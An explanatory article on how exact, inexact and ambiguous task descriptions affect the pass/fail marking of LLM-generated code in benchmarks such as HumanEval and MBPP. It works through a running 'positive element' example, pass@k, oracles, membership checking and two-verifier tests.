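# Exact and inexact task descriptions, and how they affect the testing of generated code

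## How is generated code marked right or wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Researchers measure how well a model does this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks and an automatic procedure that marks each program as passing or failing. Most of these procedures compare what the program returns with one answer written in advance. This works as long as the description allows only one right answer.

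The task description "Return a positive element of a list" is inexact because it allows more than one correct output for some inputs. An exact description allows only one output for every input. Given [1, -1, 3], a program may return either 1 or 3, since the writer left the choice open because it does not matter. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to find the correct programs among many generated ones, uses nearly the same task as its example of an inexact description. If the marking procedure accepts only 1, a correct program that returns 3 fails.

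### What a benchmark task contains

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks that set the pattern for most later benchmarks. Each task begins with a function signature (the function's name and arguments) and a docstring, a comment that describes what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model is given only this task description. Each task also has a reference solution, which is a finished function body that the benchmark treats as correct, and a set of tests, 7.7 on average. The team wrote every task by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of program code, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

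Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in the same year, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). They asked crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. They collected 974 tasks this way and ran the code to confirm that every reference solution passes its tests. This check catches a solution that contradicts its tests, but it can't catch a description that allows other answers, because the same person wrote the solution and the tests and would naturally have made the same choices in both.

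Austin and colleagues print MBPP's three tests in the prompt, whereas HumanEval's tests are hidden. When an MBPP task is inexact, a model can therefore infer from the tests which answer the task's author had in mind, but the tests may still fit more than one reading. For example, a test that expects 1 for the input [1, -1, 3] fits a task that asks for the first positive element or the smallest positive one.

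### From prompt to verdict

In HumanEval's format the running example would look like this:

```python
def positive_element(xs):
    """Return a positive element of the list xs."""
```

The harness, meaning the script that runs the benchmark, sends these two lines to the model, and the model continues the text. Chen and colleagues cut the continuation off as soon as the model starts on something new, such as another function, a class or a print statement. Suppose the model writes a loop that searches from the end of the list:

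```python
    for x in reversed(xs):
        if x > 0:
            return x
```

The harness joins the two pieces into one program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code cannot damage the host machine or reach the network. Then it runs the tests. Suppose the reference solution searches from the front, and the benchmark's author took the expected output from it:

```python
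assert positive_element([1, -1, 3]) == 1
```

The program returns 3 and the assertion requires 1, so the assertion fails. One failed assertion fails the whole task, so the program is marked incorrect even though it does exactly what the docstring says.

Whether a program passes also depends on the test harness, so it can fail for reasons that have little to do with its logic. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a study of models that repair their own code, limits each test to 15 seconds. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes several models whose code would otherwise have worked but contained stray Unicode characters, which caused syntax errors in Python. The evaluators added a step that removes these characters before the tests run.

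### The input and the rule

Every test has an input and a rule for judging the output. In the assertion above, the input is [1, -1, 3] and the rule is "equals 1", where 1 is the expected output. Equality with an expected output is the usual rule, so people tend to speak of tests as if each were just an input paired with its answer.

For many tasks, it is right to mark code correct only if its output equals the expected answer. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 10,000 problems from programming websites. In its opening example, the task is to compute a researcher's h-index, the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. For citation counts of 3, 0, 6, 1 and 4, the only correct answer is 3.

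The inputs and the rule can go wrong separately. If the inputs are too few or too easy, an incorrect program passes, which is a false acceptance. If the rule is too narrow, a correct program fails, which is a false rejection. Researchers worked on false acceptance early. Hendrycks and colleagues read the 12 programs that had passed APPS problems with only two tests and found that 8 were wrong. Among problems with three tests, 1 of 6 was wrong. The false positive rates they report are below 1% because they divide by the hundreds of problems that the model failed to solve, so 8 out of 12 is a better guide to how far a pass can be trusted.

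They made no such check for false rejections. They assumed there were none because the tests came from websites with many users. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a large user base is evidence only that each website's own judging system works, and APPS merged those systems into a single testing framework.

The best-known repair of HumanEval also added test inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests, and corrected several incorrect reference solutions. Scores fell for almost every model, and the share of programs that passed at the first attempt fell by as much as 19.3%, so many earlier passes had evidently been false acceptances. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ added about 764 tests per problem, using mutation, which alters existing inputs to make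 new ones, and differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and compares the results.

Adding inputs doesn't improve the rule, though, and on an inexact task it can make the marking worse. If the rule still requires equality, each added list with two different positive numbers is another chance for a correct program to return a different answer from the reference solution and be marked wrong.

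Earlier work scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference program, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping words. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, and they showed that wrong programs often get higher BLEU scores than right ones. They introduced tests to avoid relying on a single reference program, but the tests still compare the code's output with a single reference output.

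### Pass@1

The usual summary of a benchmark run is pass@1, the expected share of tasks on which a single generated program passes the tests. Chen and colleagues define a more general quantity, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it they generate n programs for a task, count the number c that pass, and average the following over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

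The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn at random from the n, all fail. With k = 1 it becomes (n − c)/n, and the whole expression reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass.

A made-up benchmark has three tasks and ten programs for each. The third task is the running example, and its only input is [1, -1, 3], with an expected output of 1. All ten programs for this task are correct, but three of them return 3 instead of the expected 1.

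| Task | Programs that pass | Score | Share truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B (exact) | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Positive element (inexact) | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean | | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Pass@1 comes out at 0.6, but correct marking would give 0.7. A reader can't tell from the score alone that the 0.1 difference comes from the marking and not from the model. For task B alone, pass@5 would be 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, so allowing five attempts raises the score a great deal.

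Papers estimate pass@1 in different ways. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per task. *AnCoder* (2026) uses 20 per task on HumanEval and 10 on MBPP, while *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses one, produced by always choosing the most probable next word fragment. With one program per task, the third row of the table would read either 0 or 1.

The definition of pass@1 also differs between papers, and this affects inexact tasks more directly. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) defines it as the expected share of programs that return the same output as a reference solution on every input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so in practice one compares outputs on a sample of inputs, such as a fixed set of tests. If the description is exact and the reference solution is correct, a program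 is correct exactly when it is equivalent to the reference. But "return a positive element of a list" can have several correct answers, and a program that returns a different one from the reference counts as wrong by definition, however many tests one runs.

### The oracle problem

People settle for a single expected output because the alternative takes work. The oracle problem, as software testers call it, is how to determine automatically whether a program's output is correct for a given input. An oracle is anything that can make that determination. Valentin and colleagues, who take the term from a 2015 survey of software testing, point out that some behaviour, such as a crash or corrupted memory, is bad whatever the task, and that standard tools detect it. Whether any other behaviour is bad depends on what the program is for.

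Test inputs are easier to produce than the correct outputs for them. A few lines of code can generate a million random lists of numbers, but deciding which outputs are right for each list requires knowing the task.

A reference solution avoids this problem. Its author solves the task once, runs the solution on as many inputs as they like and records the outputs. But a program returns one output per input, so this oracle can supply only one, even where the description permits several. For the running example, a better oracle is easy to write. It accepts any output that occurs in the list and is greater than zero. A program that applies such conditions instead of comparing against an expected output is called a checker. For other tasks, a checker takes more thought. If the task is to return a shortest route between two points on a map, the checker can easily confirm that the route exists, but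 it has to work out the shortest length itself to confirm that no other route is shorter.

When no automatic oracle is available, people have to judge the output. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to write docstrings for existing code. Because they had no way to run tests on a docstring, they graded 1,640 of them by hand. They accepted a docstring only if it specified the code "uniquely and accurately", and one of the most common faults was a missing detail, such as the number of decimal places in the answer. This standard is stricter than the one many benchmarks use for their own task descriptions.

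### Small functions, contest problems and repository changes

HumanEval and MBPP consist of small functions, most a few lines long. The descriptions are also short, and in MBPP they are usually one sentence.

LiveCodeBench and CodeElo take their problems from programming contests, which have longer, more careful statements and require harder algorithms. A carefully worded problem can still be inexact. In a CodeElo problem that Dai and colleagues discuss in simplified form, the program must replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. For "??" and "a", any of the 51 two-letter strings that contain an "a" is correct.

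SWE-bench uses whole software projects. The model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) from a real project on GitHub and has to change the project's code to resolve it. The tests come from the project itself, which causes other problems.

The small-function benchmarks are no longer much use for comparing the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably, and they give HumanEval as a familiar example. The software section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, covers SWE-bench and two newer benchmarks but not HumanEval. Contest problems are becoming saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues give LiveCodeBench 0.77 on a saturation index from 0 to 1, which they class as high. That class depends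 heavily on how they calculate the index. Their formula treats a benchmark of 1,000 tasks as if it had about 32, and when they removed this discount, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks they studied stayed in the same class, though the ranking hardly changed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that even SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench from August 2024, is no longer a good measure of the most capable models.

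Researchers still use the small functions, mostly with small models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) runs models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HumanEval+ and gets pass@1 scores between 34.1% and 78.0%, a wide enough spread to study. The small benchmarks are also useful for studying marking, because one person can read all 164 HumanEval descriptions in an afternoon and judge whether each has only one right answer.

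## When is a task description exact, inexact or ambiguous?

To judge whether a task description has only one right answer, a reader needs a definition of "right". Dai and colleagues start from the input-output relation, the set of all (input, output) pairs that the description permits. "Multiply two numbers" permits ((2, 2), 4), ((2, 3), 6) and infinitely many other pairs. Nobody has to write out the whole set, because the definitions only require that it exists.

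Call the relation of a description d $R_d$. The description is exact if no input has two different permitted outputs, that is, if for every input i and all outputs o and o′

$$(i, o) \in R_d \ \text{ and }\ (i, o') \in R_d \ \Longrightarrow\ o = o'$$

Otherwise it is inexact. A program p, whose output on the input i is p(i), is correct if all its pairs belong to the relation:

$$(i, p(i)) \in R_d \quad \text{for every input } i$$

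For "return a positive element of a list", the relation contains both ([1, -1, 3], 1) and ([1, -1, 3], 3), so the description is inexact. One input with more than one correct output makes a description inexact, even if every other input has only one. By this definition, a program that returns the first positive element it finds is correct whether it searches from the front of the list or the end.

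This definition of correctness doesn't mention a reference solution. If the description is exact, all correct programs give the same output on every input, so they form a single equivalence class and any of them can serve as the reference. If it is inexact, correct programs fall into at least two such classes, and a reference solution represents only one.

Dai and colleagues also assume that every input has at least one permitted output. The list [-1, -2] has no positive element, so it isn't a valid input for the running example, and a program may do anything with it. Real descriptions rarely specify which inputs are invalid. Dai and colleagues work around this by instructing the model to write programs that check their inputs and raise an error on invalid ones.

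The assumption also excludes contradictory descriptions. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), a study of how models handle flawed descriptions, defines these as descriptions with conflicting statements, such as two incompatible requirements for the result. If no output can meet both requirements for some input, the relation has no pair for that input, and no program can be correct.

### Counting the correct functions

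A program can choose separately for each input, so if the inputs allow k₁, k₂, k₃, … outputs, there are k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × … correct functions. Shaw, Juba and Meel (2023), in *An Approximate Skolem Function Counter*, prove this for specifications written as logical formulas. An exact description allows one output for each input, so there is only one correct function. If the only inputs to the running example are [1, -1, 3], [4] and [2, 5, 7], which allow two, one and three outputs, there are 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 correct functions.

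The number of correct functions grows fast. There are 27 lists of three numbers drawn from -1, 1 and 3. One of them, [-1, -1, -1], has no positive element. Of the other 26, 12 contain both a 1 and a 3 and so allow two outputs, and 14 allow one. Multiplying the number of allowed outputs for each of the 26 lists gives 2¹², or 4,096, correct functions. A tester who runs all 26 lists and requires the same outputs as a reference solution will reject 4,095 of them.

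But that ratio exaggerates the practical problem. Most of the 4,096 functions pick 1 for some lists and 3 for others without any pattern, and nobody would write them. People and models write programs that return the first, last, smallest or largest positive element. The number of correct programs that fail in practice depends on how often a model's program follows a different rule from the reference solution.

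Shaw and colleagues suggest the number of permitted functions as a warning sign for specification writers. A very large number often means that the specification is vague and needs strengthening, and an order of magnitude is enough to tell. This is a rough guide at best, because a single harmless choice, repeated over many inputs, also gives a huge number. One of their examples is a program that splits a number into two factors, neither of them 1, so it may split 12 into 3 × 4 or 2 × 6. Seven of the numbers from 1 to 31 can be split in more than one way, and multiplying the options for each gives 288 permitted functions, though someone who asks for a factorisation may be happy with any of them.

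### Two meanings of "distinct"

An inexact description leaves open a detail that doesn't matter, whereas a reader can interpret an ambiguous one in a way its author did not intend. Dai and colleagues give the example "find three distinct elements of a given list that sum to zero", where "distinct" may mean that the elements are at different positions or that they have different values.

If the elements only have to be at different positions in the list [-1, -1, 2, 0, 1], a program may use both copies of -1, so (-1, -1, 2) and (-1, 0, 1) are both right answers. If their values have to differ, only (-1, 0, 1) is right. The author presumably had one of these rules in mind, and that rule determines whether a program that returns (-1, -1, 2) is correct.

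The description is still inexact after the meaning of "distinct" is settled. For [-2, -1, 0, 1, 2], both (-2, 0, 2) and (-1, 0, 1) sum to zero and are correct under either reading. The description is therefore both ambiguous and inexact. Dai and colleagues regard the ambiguity as a likely fault, but the freedom to choose between correct answers as probably harmless, even desirable.

A description can also be ambiguous when each of its readings is exact. Task 40 of HumanEval would be such a description without the examples in its docstring. The program only has to return True or False, depending on whether a list has three distinct elements that sum to zero. "Distinct" could mean that the elements have different positions or different values. Under either reading, each list has one right answer, but the answers differ for [-1, -1, 2]. One docstring example resolves the ambiguity by giving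 True for [1, 3, -2, 1], which is correct only if the program may use both copies of 1.

This gives four combinations. The order of the numbers within a triple doesn't matter here.

| | Each reading allows one output per input | At least one reading allows several |
|---|---|---|
| **One reading** | "Return the sum of a list of integers." For [1, -1, 3]: 3 | "Return a positive element of a list." For [1, -1, 3]: 1 or 3 |
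| **Several readings** | "Decide whether three distinct elements sum to zero." For [-1, -1, 2]: True by position, False by value | "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero." For [-1, -1, 2, 0, 1]: (-1, -1, 2) or (-1, 0, 1) by position, only (-1, 0, 1) by value |

For tasks in the left column, a tester can check that the output equals an expected output, while tasks in the right column need a checker that accepts every permitted output. No checker can resolve the ambiguity in the bottom row. If the tester accepts answers that fit either reading, programs that the task's author would call wrong will pass. If the tester picks one reading, programs will fail because their writers picked the other. Somebody has to change the text or find out what the author meant.

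*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives another example for the bottom left cell. The task is to delete repeated connections, which may mean deleting every copy of a repeated connection or only the second and later copies. If the connections are a, b and a, the first rule leaves b and the second leaves a and b. Each rule gives a single result, and no sensible author would accept both results.

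### One intended program

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, set the problem up differently. In their formulation a description d has a set of feasible interpretations,

$$\mathbb{I}(d) = \{P_1, P_2, \dots\}$$

Each interpretation is a program, and one of them, P\*, is the program that the description's author intended. They call a description underspecified if it has more than one interpretation, and they use the word for ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions.

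For some tasks, it makes sense to speak of one intended program. MBPP's task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that may mix integers, decimals and strings. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but MBPP's tests require the largest integer. For a list that contains 2, 3.5 and a word, the model's programs return 3.5, while the tests require 2. A person who needs one of these results would hardly be content with the other.

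It fits the running example badly. On the 26 lists above, there are 4,096 interpretations, and by definition the author intended only one. The other 4,095 are misreadings, even if the author would have accepted any of them.

A description's set of interpretations doesn't by itself show whether the description is ambiguous or inexact. "Return the top positive element of a list" is ambiguous, since "top" may mean first or largest. On the input [1, -1, 3], the first reading gives 1 and the second gives 3. "Return a positive element of a list" is inexact, and it also gives 1 or 3 on that input. Both descriptions therefore have the same set of interpretations there, one program that returns 1 and one that returns 3. Yet one of the two programs is wrong for the ambiguous description, while both are right for the inexact one.

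Treating each interpretation as a relation instead of a single program preserves the difference between inexact and ambiguous descriptions. A description is then ambiguous if it has more than one plausible relation, and each relation is itself exact or inexact. A program is correct if all its input-output pairs belong to the relation that the description's author intended. Dai and colleagues cover the case of a single relation, because they assume that no description is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis cover the case in which every relation is exact.

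For their experiments, Richter and Papadakis take P\* from the original benchmark. On an inexact task, P\* is therefore whatever the reference solution does, and calling that "intended" may be too strong. A crowdworker who wrote a loop from the front of a list may never have thought about starting from the end, but a model that always returned the last positive element would still count as having settled on a wrong interpretation.

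### Who decides that a detail is unimportant?

The formal definition of exactness does not mention importance, because whoever decides which pairs belong to the relation has already judged what matters. In a later paper from the same group, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign this decision to the user. They take a text to denote the pairs that the user intends, which only the user knows.

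*Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks* (Nandan and Kumar, 2025) uses the beginner's exercise "Find the index of the smallest digit ('0' to '9') in s", with the example that '2025' gives 1. The description doesn't specify what to return if s has no digits, or which index to return if the smallest digit occurs more than once. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a program without asking for clarification. The program returns -1 if there are no digits and the index of the first occurrence if the smallest digit is repeated.

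Nandan and Kumar treat both gaps as ambiguity because they assume that the programmer has a target interpretation in mind. This is convincing for a string without digits, since the calling code can't recognise the result if the function returns -1 and the caller expects the length of the string. The case of a repeated digit is less clear. In '1001' the smallest digit appears at positions 1 and 2. The description is ambiguous if the user wants to cut the string at the first zero, because only position 1 is right, but it is inexact if the user just wants to find some zero, because either position works.

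A description that leaves out details on purpose can be either inexact or ambiguous. Nandan and Kumar recall that Schneider called in 1978 for programming exercises that omit details so that students have to assume a reasonable interpretation. Such an exercise is inexact if the teacher accepts every reasonable interpretation. In recent courses that use similar descriptions, the teacher keeps a hidden target program, and students may try inputs on it to find out what it does before they write their own. Only one behaviour is correct in these courses, so the description is ambiguous until the student has tried enough inputs to identify it.

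Linguists make a similar distinction. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, call underspecification "indifferent" when the speaker accepts any of several outcomes, and "pragmatic" when the speaker has unspoken preferences about the missing detail and expects the listener to infer them. Variation in how listeners fill in the detail is harmless unless it goes against such a preference, in which case communication has failed.

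In two of the cases that Wagner and colleagues describe, it's hard to tell whether a description is inexact or ambiguous even when the speaker can be asked. In one, the speaker has a latent preference and discovers it only on seeing a result. Dai and colleagues give a prompt that could easily lead to this: "generate a script that extracts all customers from a CSV" (a plain-text table). The script may print the customers or save them to a file, and it may or may not sort them. If the user says beforehand that the order doesn't matter, but then sees 2,000 unsorted names and finds that it does, it's hard to say whether the original prompt was inexact or ambiguous.

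The other case is delegation. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" has not formed a view on the details and trusts the engineer to choose well. The manager would accept many choices but not all, and couldn't list the acceptable ones in advance. A relation exists in some sense, but the manager has left part of it for the engineer to define.

Authors sometimes state whether any correct answer is acceptable. Contest problems, for example, often include "If there are multiple answers, print any of them". Grammar also helps a little. "A positive element" suggests that any will do, while "the index of the smallest digit" suggests that the writer thought there was only one, which makes an oversight more likely than indifference.

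An example can rule out a reading, as the one in HumanEval's task 40 does, but an ordinary example can't show that another output would also be acceptable. If the docstring of the running example gives 1 for [1, -1, 3], its author could equally want the first positive element or accept any positive element. Adding such examples can therefore make a description look more exact than its author intended.

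HumanEval's task 154 asks whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs in the first. The description doesn't mention an empty second word. Programmers usually consider the empty string part of every string, so the answer would be True, as in the reference solution. But a reader could also think that there is no word to find and expect False. Dai, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-Flash formalised the task sometimes one way and sometimes the other. They conclude that such a disagreement can reveal the alternatives, but only the author or user can choose between them.

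Once the reading is fixed, a task description is clearly either exact or inexact. Whether it is inexact or ambiguous depends on what its author wants, and the text alone can establish that only if the author stated or clearly signalled that different results are acceptable.

### Two experts and two verifiers

People who maintain a benchmark often can't ask a task's author what the description means, so they need a test that doesn't depend on the author. Bercovich (2026) proposes one in *Good Benchmarks*, an essay based on work on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Two experts read the description, and each writes a verifier, a program that decides whether a solution is right. The description is well specified if every solution that passes one verifier also passes the other.

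For "return a positive element of a list", both experts would check that the output occurs in the list and is greater than zero. Their verifiers accept the same programs, so the description passes, although it is inexact. For "find three distinct elements that sum to zero", one expert may require distinct positions and the other distinct values. A program that returns (-1, -1, 2) then passes only the first verifier, so the description fails. The test detects ambiguity but not inexactness, because the result depends on whether two readers arrive at the same relation, regardless of how many outputs that relation permits.

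A good description therefore does not have to be exact. Bercovich advises being as broad as possible and as specific as necessary. When an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, Bercovich recommends either accepting them all or tightening the instruction, and considers tightening usually easier because verifiers are the hard part. For example, tightening the instruction to "Return the first positive element" would let the benchmark's author go back to comparing outputs for equality.

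But tightening a task description can cause problems. The tighter task partly measures whether the model noticed the word "first". Bercovich similarly objects to tasks that fail an agent for putting a dollar sign where the author wanted a plain number, because they measure whether the agent follows a format and not whether it has the skill in question. Every added word can also introduce an ambiguity. In one of Nandan and Kumar's exercises, "Find the first vowel in s", the correct answer is the vowel that comes first in vowel order, so an "a" near the end of the string beats an "e" at the start. Most readers would look for the vowel that comes earliest in the string.

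Wagner and colleagues measure how much a writer saves by leaving a choice open. In the simplest case, their "task specificity" is the logarithm of the ratio of possible results to acceptable ones. With base 2, this is the number of yes-or-no decisions that the writer has to convey. For the 26 lists above, there are 3²⁶ functions that return -1, 1 or 3. Specifying one of them takes 41.2 bits, and specifying the group of 4,096 correct ones takes 29.2, so the inexact description saves 12 bits. In English the saving is tiny, because the single word "first" settles all 12 decisions. In a task like the CSV script, the open details are mostly unrelated, so the writer would need a separate phrase for each.

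Bercovich offers the two-verifier test only as a rough guide, and it can miss a problem when both experts share an assumption that the description's author didn't make. In MBPP's task 294, both might well take "maximum" to mean the largest number, integer or not, and write verifiers that agree. The description would pass, but programs that follow it would still fail MBPP's tests. The two-verifier test only finds disagreement among readers, so a benchmark's author should also run the experts' verifiers on the reference solution.

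### When are two outputs the same?

The definition of exactness requires o = o′, so exactness depends on when two outputs count as equal. Letter case alone can decide whether a task is exact. Dai and colleagues collected 64 problems from the contest benchmark CodeElo whose statements explicitly allow more than one answer. They then removed 33 in which the only freedom was to print "YES" or "Yes", which left 31. The 33 they removed are inexact only if outputs that differ in letter case count as different.

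The order of elements has the same effect. Under the reading that requires different values, the list [-1, -1, 2, 0, 1] has one right triple if order doesn't matter and six if it does, from (-1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, -1). A test that compares ordered triples will reject five of the six.

Differences in case or order are easy to handle. We can treat outputs that differ only in case, or only in order, as the same output, and apply the definition to the resulting groups. A tester does the same by converting both outputs to lower case or sorting them before comparing.

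Rounding makes it harder to tell whether a description is exact. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so two correct programs for "Return the sum of a list" can give different outputs if they add the numbers in different orders. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. Tests usually allow for this by accepting any number within some tolerance, but that doesn't sort outputs into separate groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, 1.000 matches 1.009 and 1.009 matches 1.018, but 1.000 doesn't match 1.018. It is cleaner to treat such a description as inexact, permitting a small range of outputs around the true value.

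### State, randomness and links between inputs

Dai and colleagues model a program as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. This suits small algorithms, but not a function that hands out ticket numbers, which should return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second even though the input hasn't changed. The model also leaves out anything a program does besides returning a value. For example, the CSV script could print the customers or save them to a file, and might return nothing in either case. For whole projects, Dai and colleagues suggest describing behaviour by execution traces, which are records of the requests a program receives, the changes it makes to its state and its effects on other systems.

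Randomness causes a milder problem. A program that picks one of the positive elements at random isn't a function, but every answer it gives is right. One can extend the definition to such programs by requiring every possible output to be permitted. This still doesn't cover a task such as "shuffle the list fairly". A fair shuffle can produce any ordering, so a tester can't tell from one output that the program is unfair, and has to run it many times and compare frequencies.

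Some requirements link the outputs for several inputs, and no input-output relation can express them. Take "Return a positive element, and always the same one however the list is ordered". For the inputs [1, 3] and [3, 1], two functions satisfy this, one that returns 1 both times and one that returns 3 both times. A relation that permits both functions has to allow 1 and 3 as outputs for each input. But correctness is defined for each input-output pair separately, so the relation also permits a function that returns 1 for [1, 3] and 3 for [3, 1], which violates the requirement. The number of functions a relation permits is always the product of the numbers of outputs it allows for each input, here 2 × 2 = 4, and only two of these functions meet the requirement.

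Such demands are common. A program that assigns every customer a different number has to satisfy one, and so does a pair of programs that compress and restore a file. Sometimes one can rewrite the task so that a single input contains everything, for example by passing in the whole list of customers. Richter and Papadakis's formulation doesn't need this step, because a set of programs can include the two consistent functions and leave out the two mixed ones. Under their definition, though, only one of the two consistent functions would be the intended program.

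## Why does a pass/fail check fail when several answers are right?

Suppose a benchmark has three tests for "Return a positive element of a list", with the inputs [5], [1, -1, 3] and [2, 7]. The reference solution returns the first positive element, so the expected outputs are 5, 1 and 2. A program that returns the last positive element is also correct, but it gives 5, 3 and 7, so it fails two of the tests. A program that returns the first element, positive or not, passes all three, even though it would wrongly return -4 for [-4, 6].

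The first-element program passes because none of the lists starts with a negative number. The last-positive program fails because the tests accept only one of the answers that the description allows.

### Checking for membership

A tester can remove the false rejection by comparing each output with the set of all permitted outputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, their study of how well models turn contest problems into formal specifications, define tests this way. Each test is a pair of an input $x_i$ and the set $Y_i$ of all correct outputs for it. A program p passes if

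$$p(x_i) \in Y_i \quad \text{for every test } (x_i, Y_i)$$

The sets for the three inputs above are {5}, {1, 3} and {2, 7}, so the last-positive program now passes. If a description is exact, every set has one member and the rule is the same as equality.

The first-element program also still passes, because 5, 1 and 2 are all permitted. Checking for membership in the set of permitted answers improves the rule for judging outputs, but the test inputs are as weak as before. Agarwal and colleagues point out that passing such tests doesn't establish that a program is correct on any other input.

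The new rule can even let more wrong programs through. A program that returns the last element of the list, whatever its sign, gives 5, 3 and 7 on the three tests. These answers happen to be right, so it passes under membership. Equality rejects it only because it doesn't always give the same right answer as the reference. The tests don't expose its bug, which appears on lists such as [6, -4], where it returns -4. Adding [-4, 6] and [6, -4], which both have 6 as their only correct output, catches both wrong programs.

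| Inputs and rule | Last positive element (correct) | First element (wrong) | Last element (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, equality | fails | passes | fails |
| Three inputs, membership | passes | passes | passes |
| Five inputs, equality | fails | fails | fails |
| Five inputs, membership | passes | fails | fails |

A tester could also keep the equality rule and use only inputs with one correct output, such as [5], [-4, 6] and [6, -4]. Every correct program would pass these tests, but so would an incorrect one that adds up the positive elements. Given a list with two positive elements, such as [2, 7], that program would return 9. Some bugs appear only on inputs that allow several outputs, so leaving these inputs out avoids rejecting correct programs but can let incorrect ones pass.

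For a short list of numbers, a tester can write out every permitted output. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this is impractical. The task is to order items so that each comes after the items it depends on, such as jobs that must wait for other jobs. Ten jobs can have up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, valid orders. The tester then has to write a program that checks whether an output is valid, as contest sites do with their checkers.

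### Behaviour that the description leaves open

A test can be unfair even though the reference solution passes it. To see why, compare what the tests, the description and the reference each fix. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, do this with three sets of behaviours, written here for tests T, a description d and a reference solution G:

$$\mathcal{B}(T) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(d) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

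The tests check only part of what the description requires. The reference does everything the description requires and also makes incidental choices. In the running example, the description requires the output to be in the list and greater than zero. The reference meets both conditions and also always returns the first positive element, which the description doesn't require.

A test that requires 1 for [1, -1, 3] enforces this incidental choice. The reference returns 1, but the task doesn't require it, so the test breaks the first inclusion. A program can then fail the test even though it does everything the task requires, as Yao and colleagues note in an appendix.

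The TestJack paper assumes that benchmarks don't fail correct programs. TestJack looks for hidden faults in programs that have already passed a benchmark, so the finding that about a third of these programs violate a requirement is about faulty programs that were accepted. TestJack never examines any correct programs that the benchmark failed.

TestJack's own tests would also be unfair if it took them from the reference alone, because they would penalise programs for making different incidental choices. Instead, a language model writes tests from the description, and TestJack keeps those that the reference passes. A second model then rejects any test of behaviour that the description doesn't request. This step should remove "equals 1", but it depends on the model's judgement of the description.

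That judgement is hard when a requirement is only implied. Most people would expect a function that returns a positive element to leave the list unchanged, even though the description doesn't say so. Yao and colleagues decide such cases by looking at how other models behave. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, the researchers attribute the failure to the description rather than the program. Otherwise, they treat the requirement as something a reader could infer.

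This rule can't distinguish a requirement from a habit. If the second model mistakenly accepts a test for the first positive element, few models would fail it, because most programmers search a list from the front and models probably do too. The rule would then classify "first" as an implied requirement and count the program that returns the last positive element as wrong. Yao and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that models skip a clear requirement because they share a misreading or because their training gave no credit for untested behaviour.

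Sometimes the incidental choice comes from the programming language. Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set's elements, and a set of words can come out in a different order each time the program starts. If a benchmark's author runs the reference solution once and records the order, the test requires an order that neither the description nor the language guarantees, and even the reference solution may fail it on the next run.

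### The effect on scores

As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks are inexact and that the tests reject half of the correct programs for these tasks. A model that never makes a mistake passes all the exact tasks and half of the inexact ones, so its score is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$$

The highest possible score is therefore 85%. A weak model loses fewer points because it writes fewer correct programs that the tests could reject. For example, a model that solves 40% of the tasks of each kind scores 34%.

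These sums assume that the tests reject the same share of every model's correct programs, but some models match the reference's choices more often than others. Let models A and B each solve 80% of the tasks of both kinds. On inexact tasks, 90% of A's correct programs match the reference, but only 40% of B's do. Their scores are

$$A: 0.8 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9) = 0.776 \qquad B: 0.8 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4) = 0.656$$

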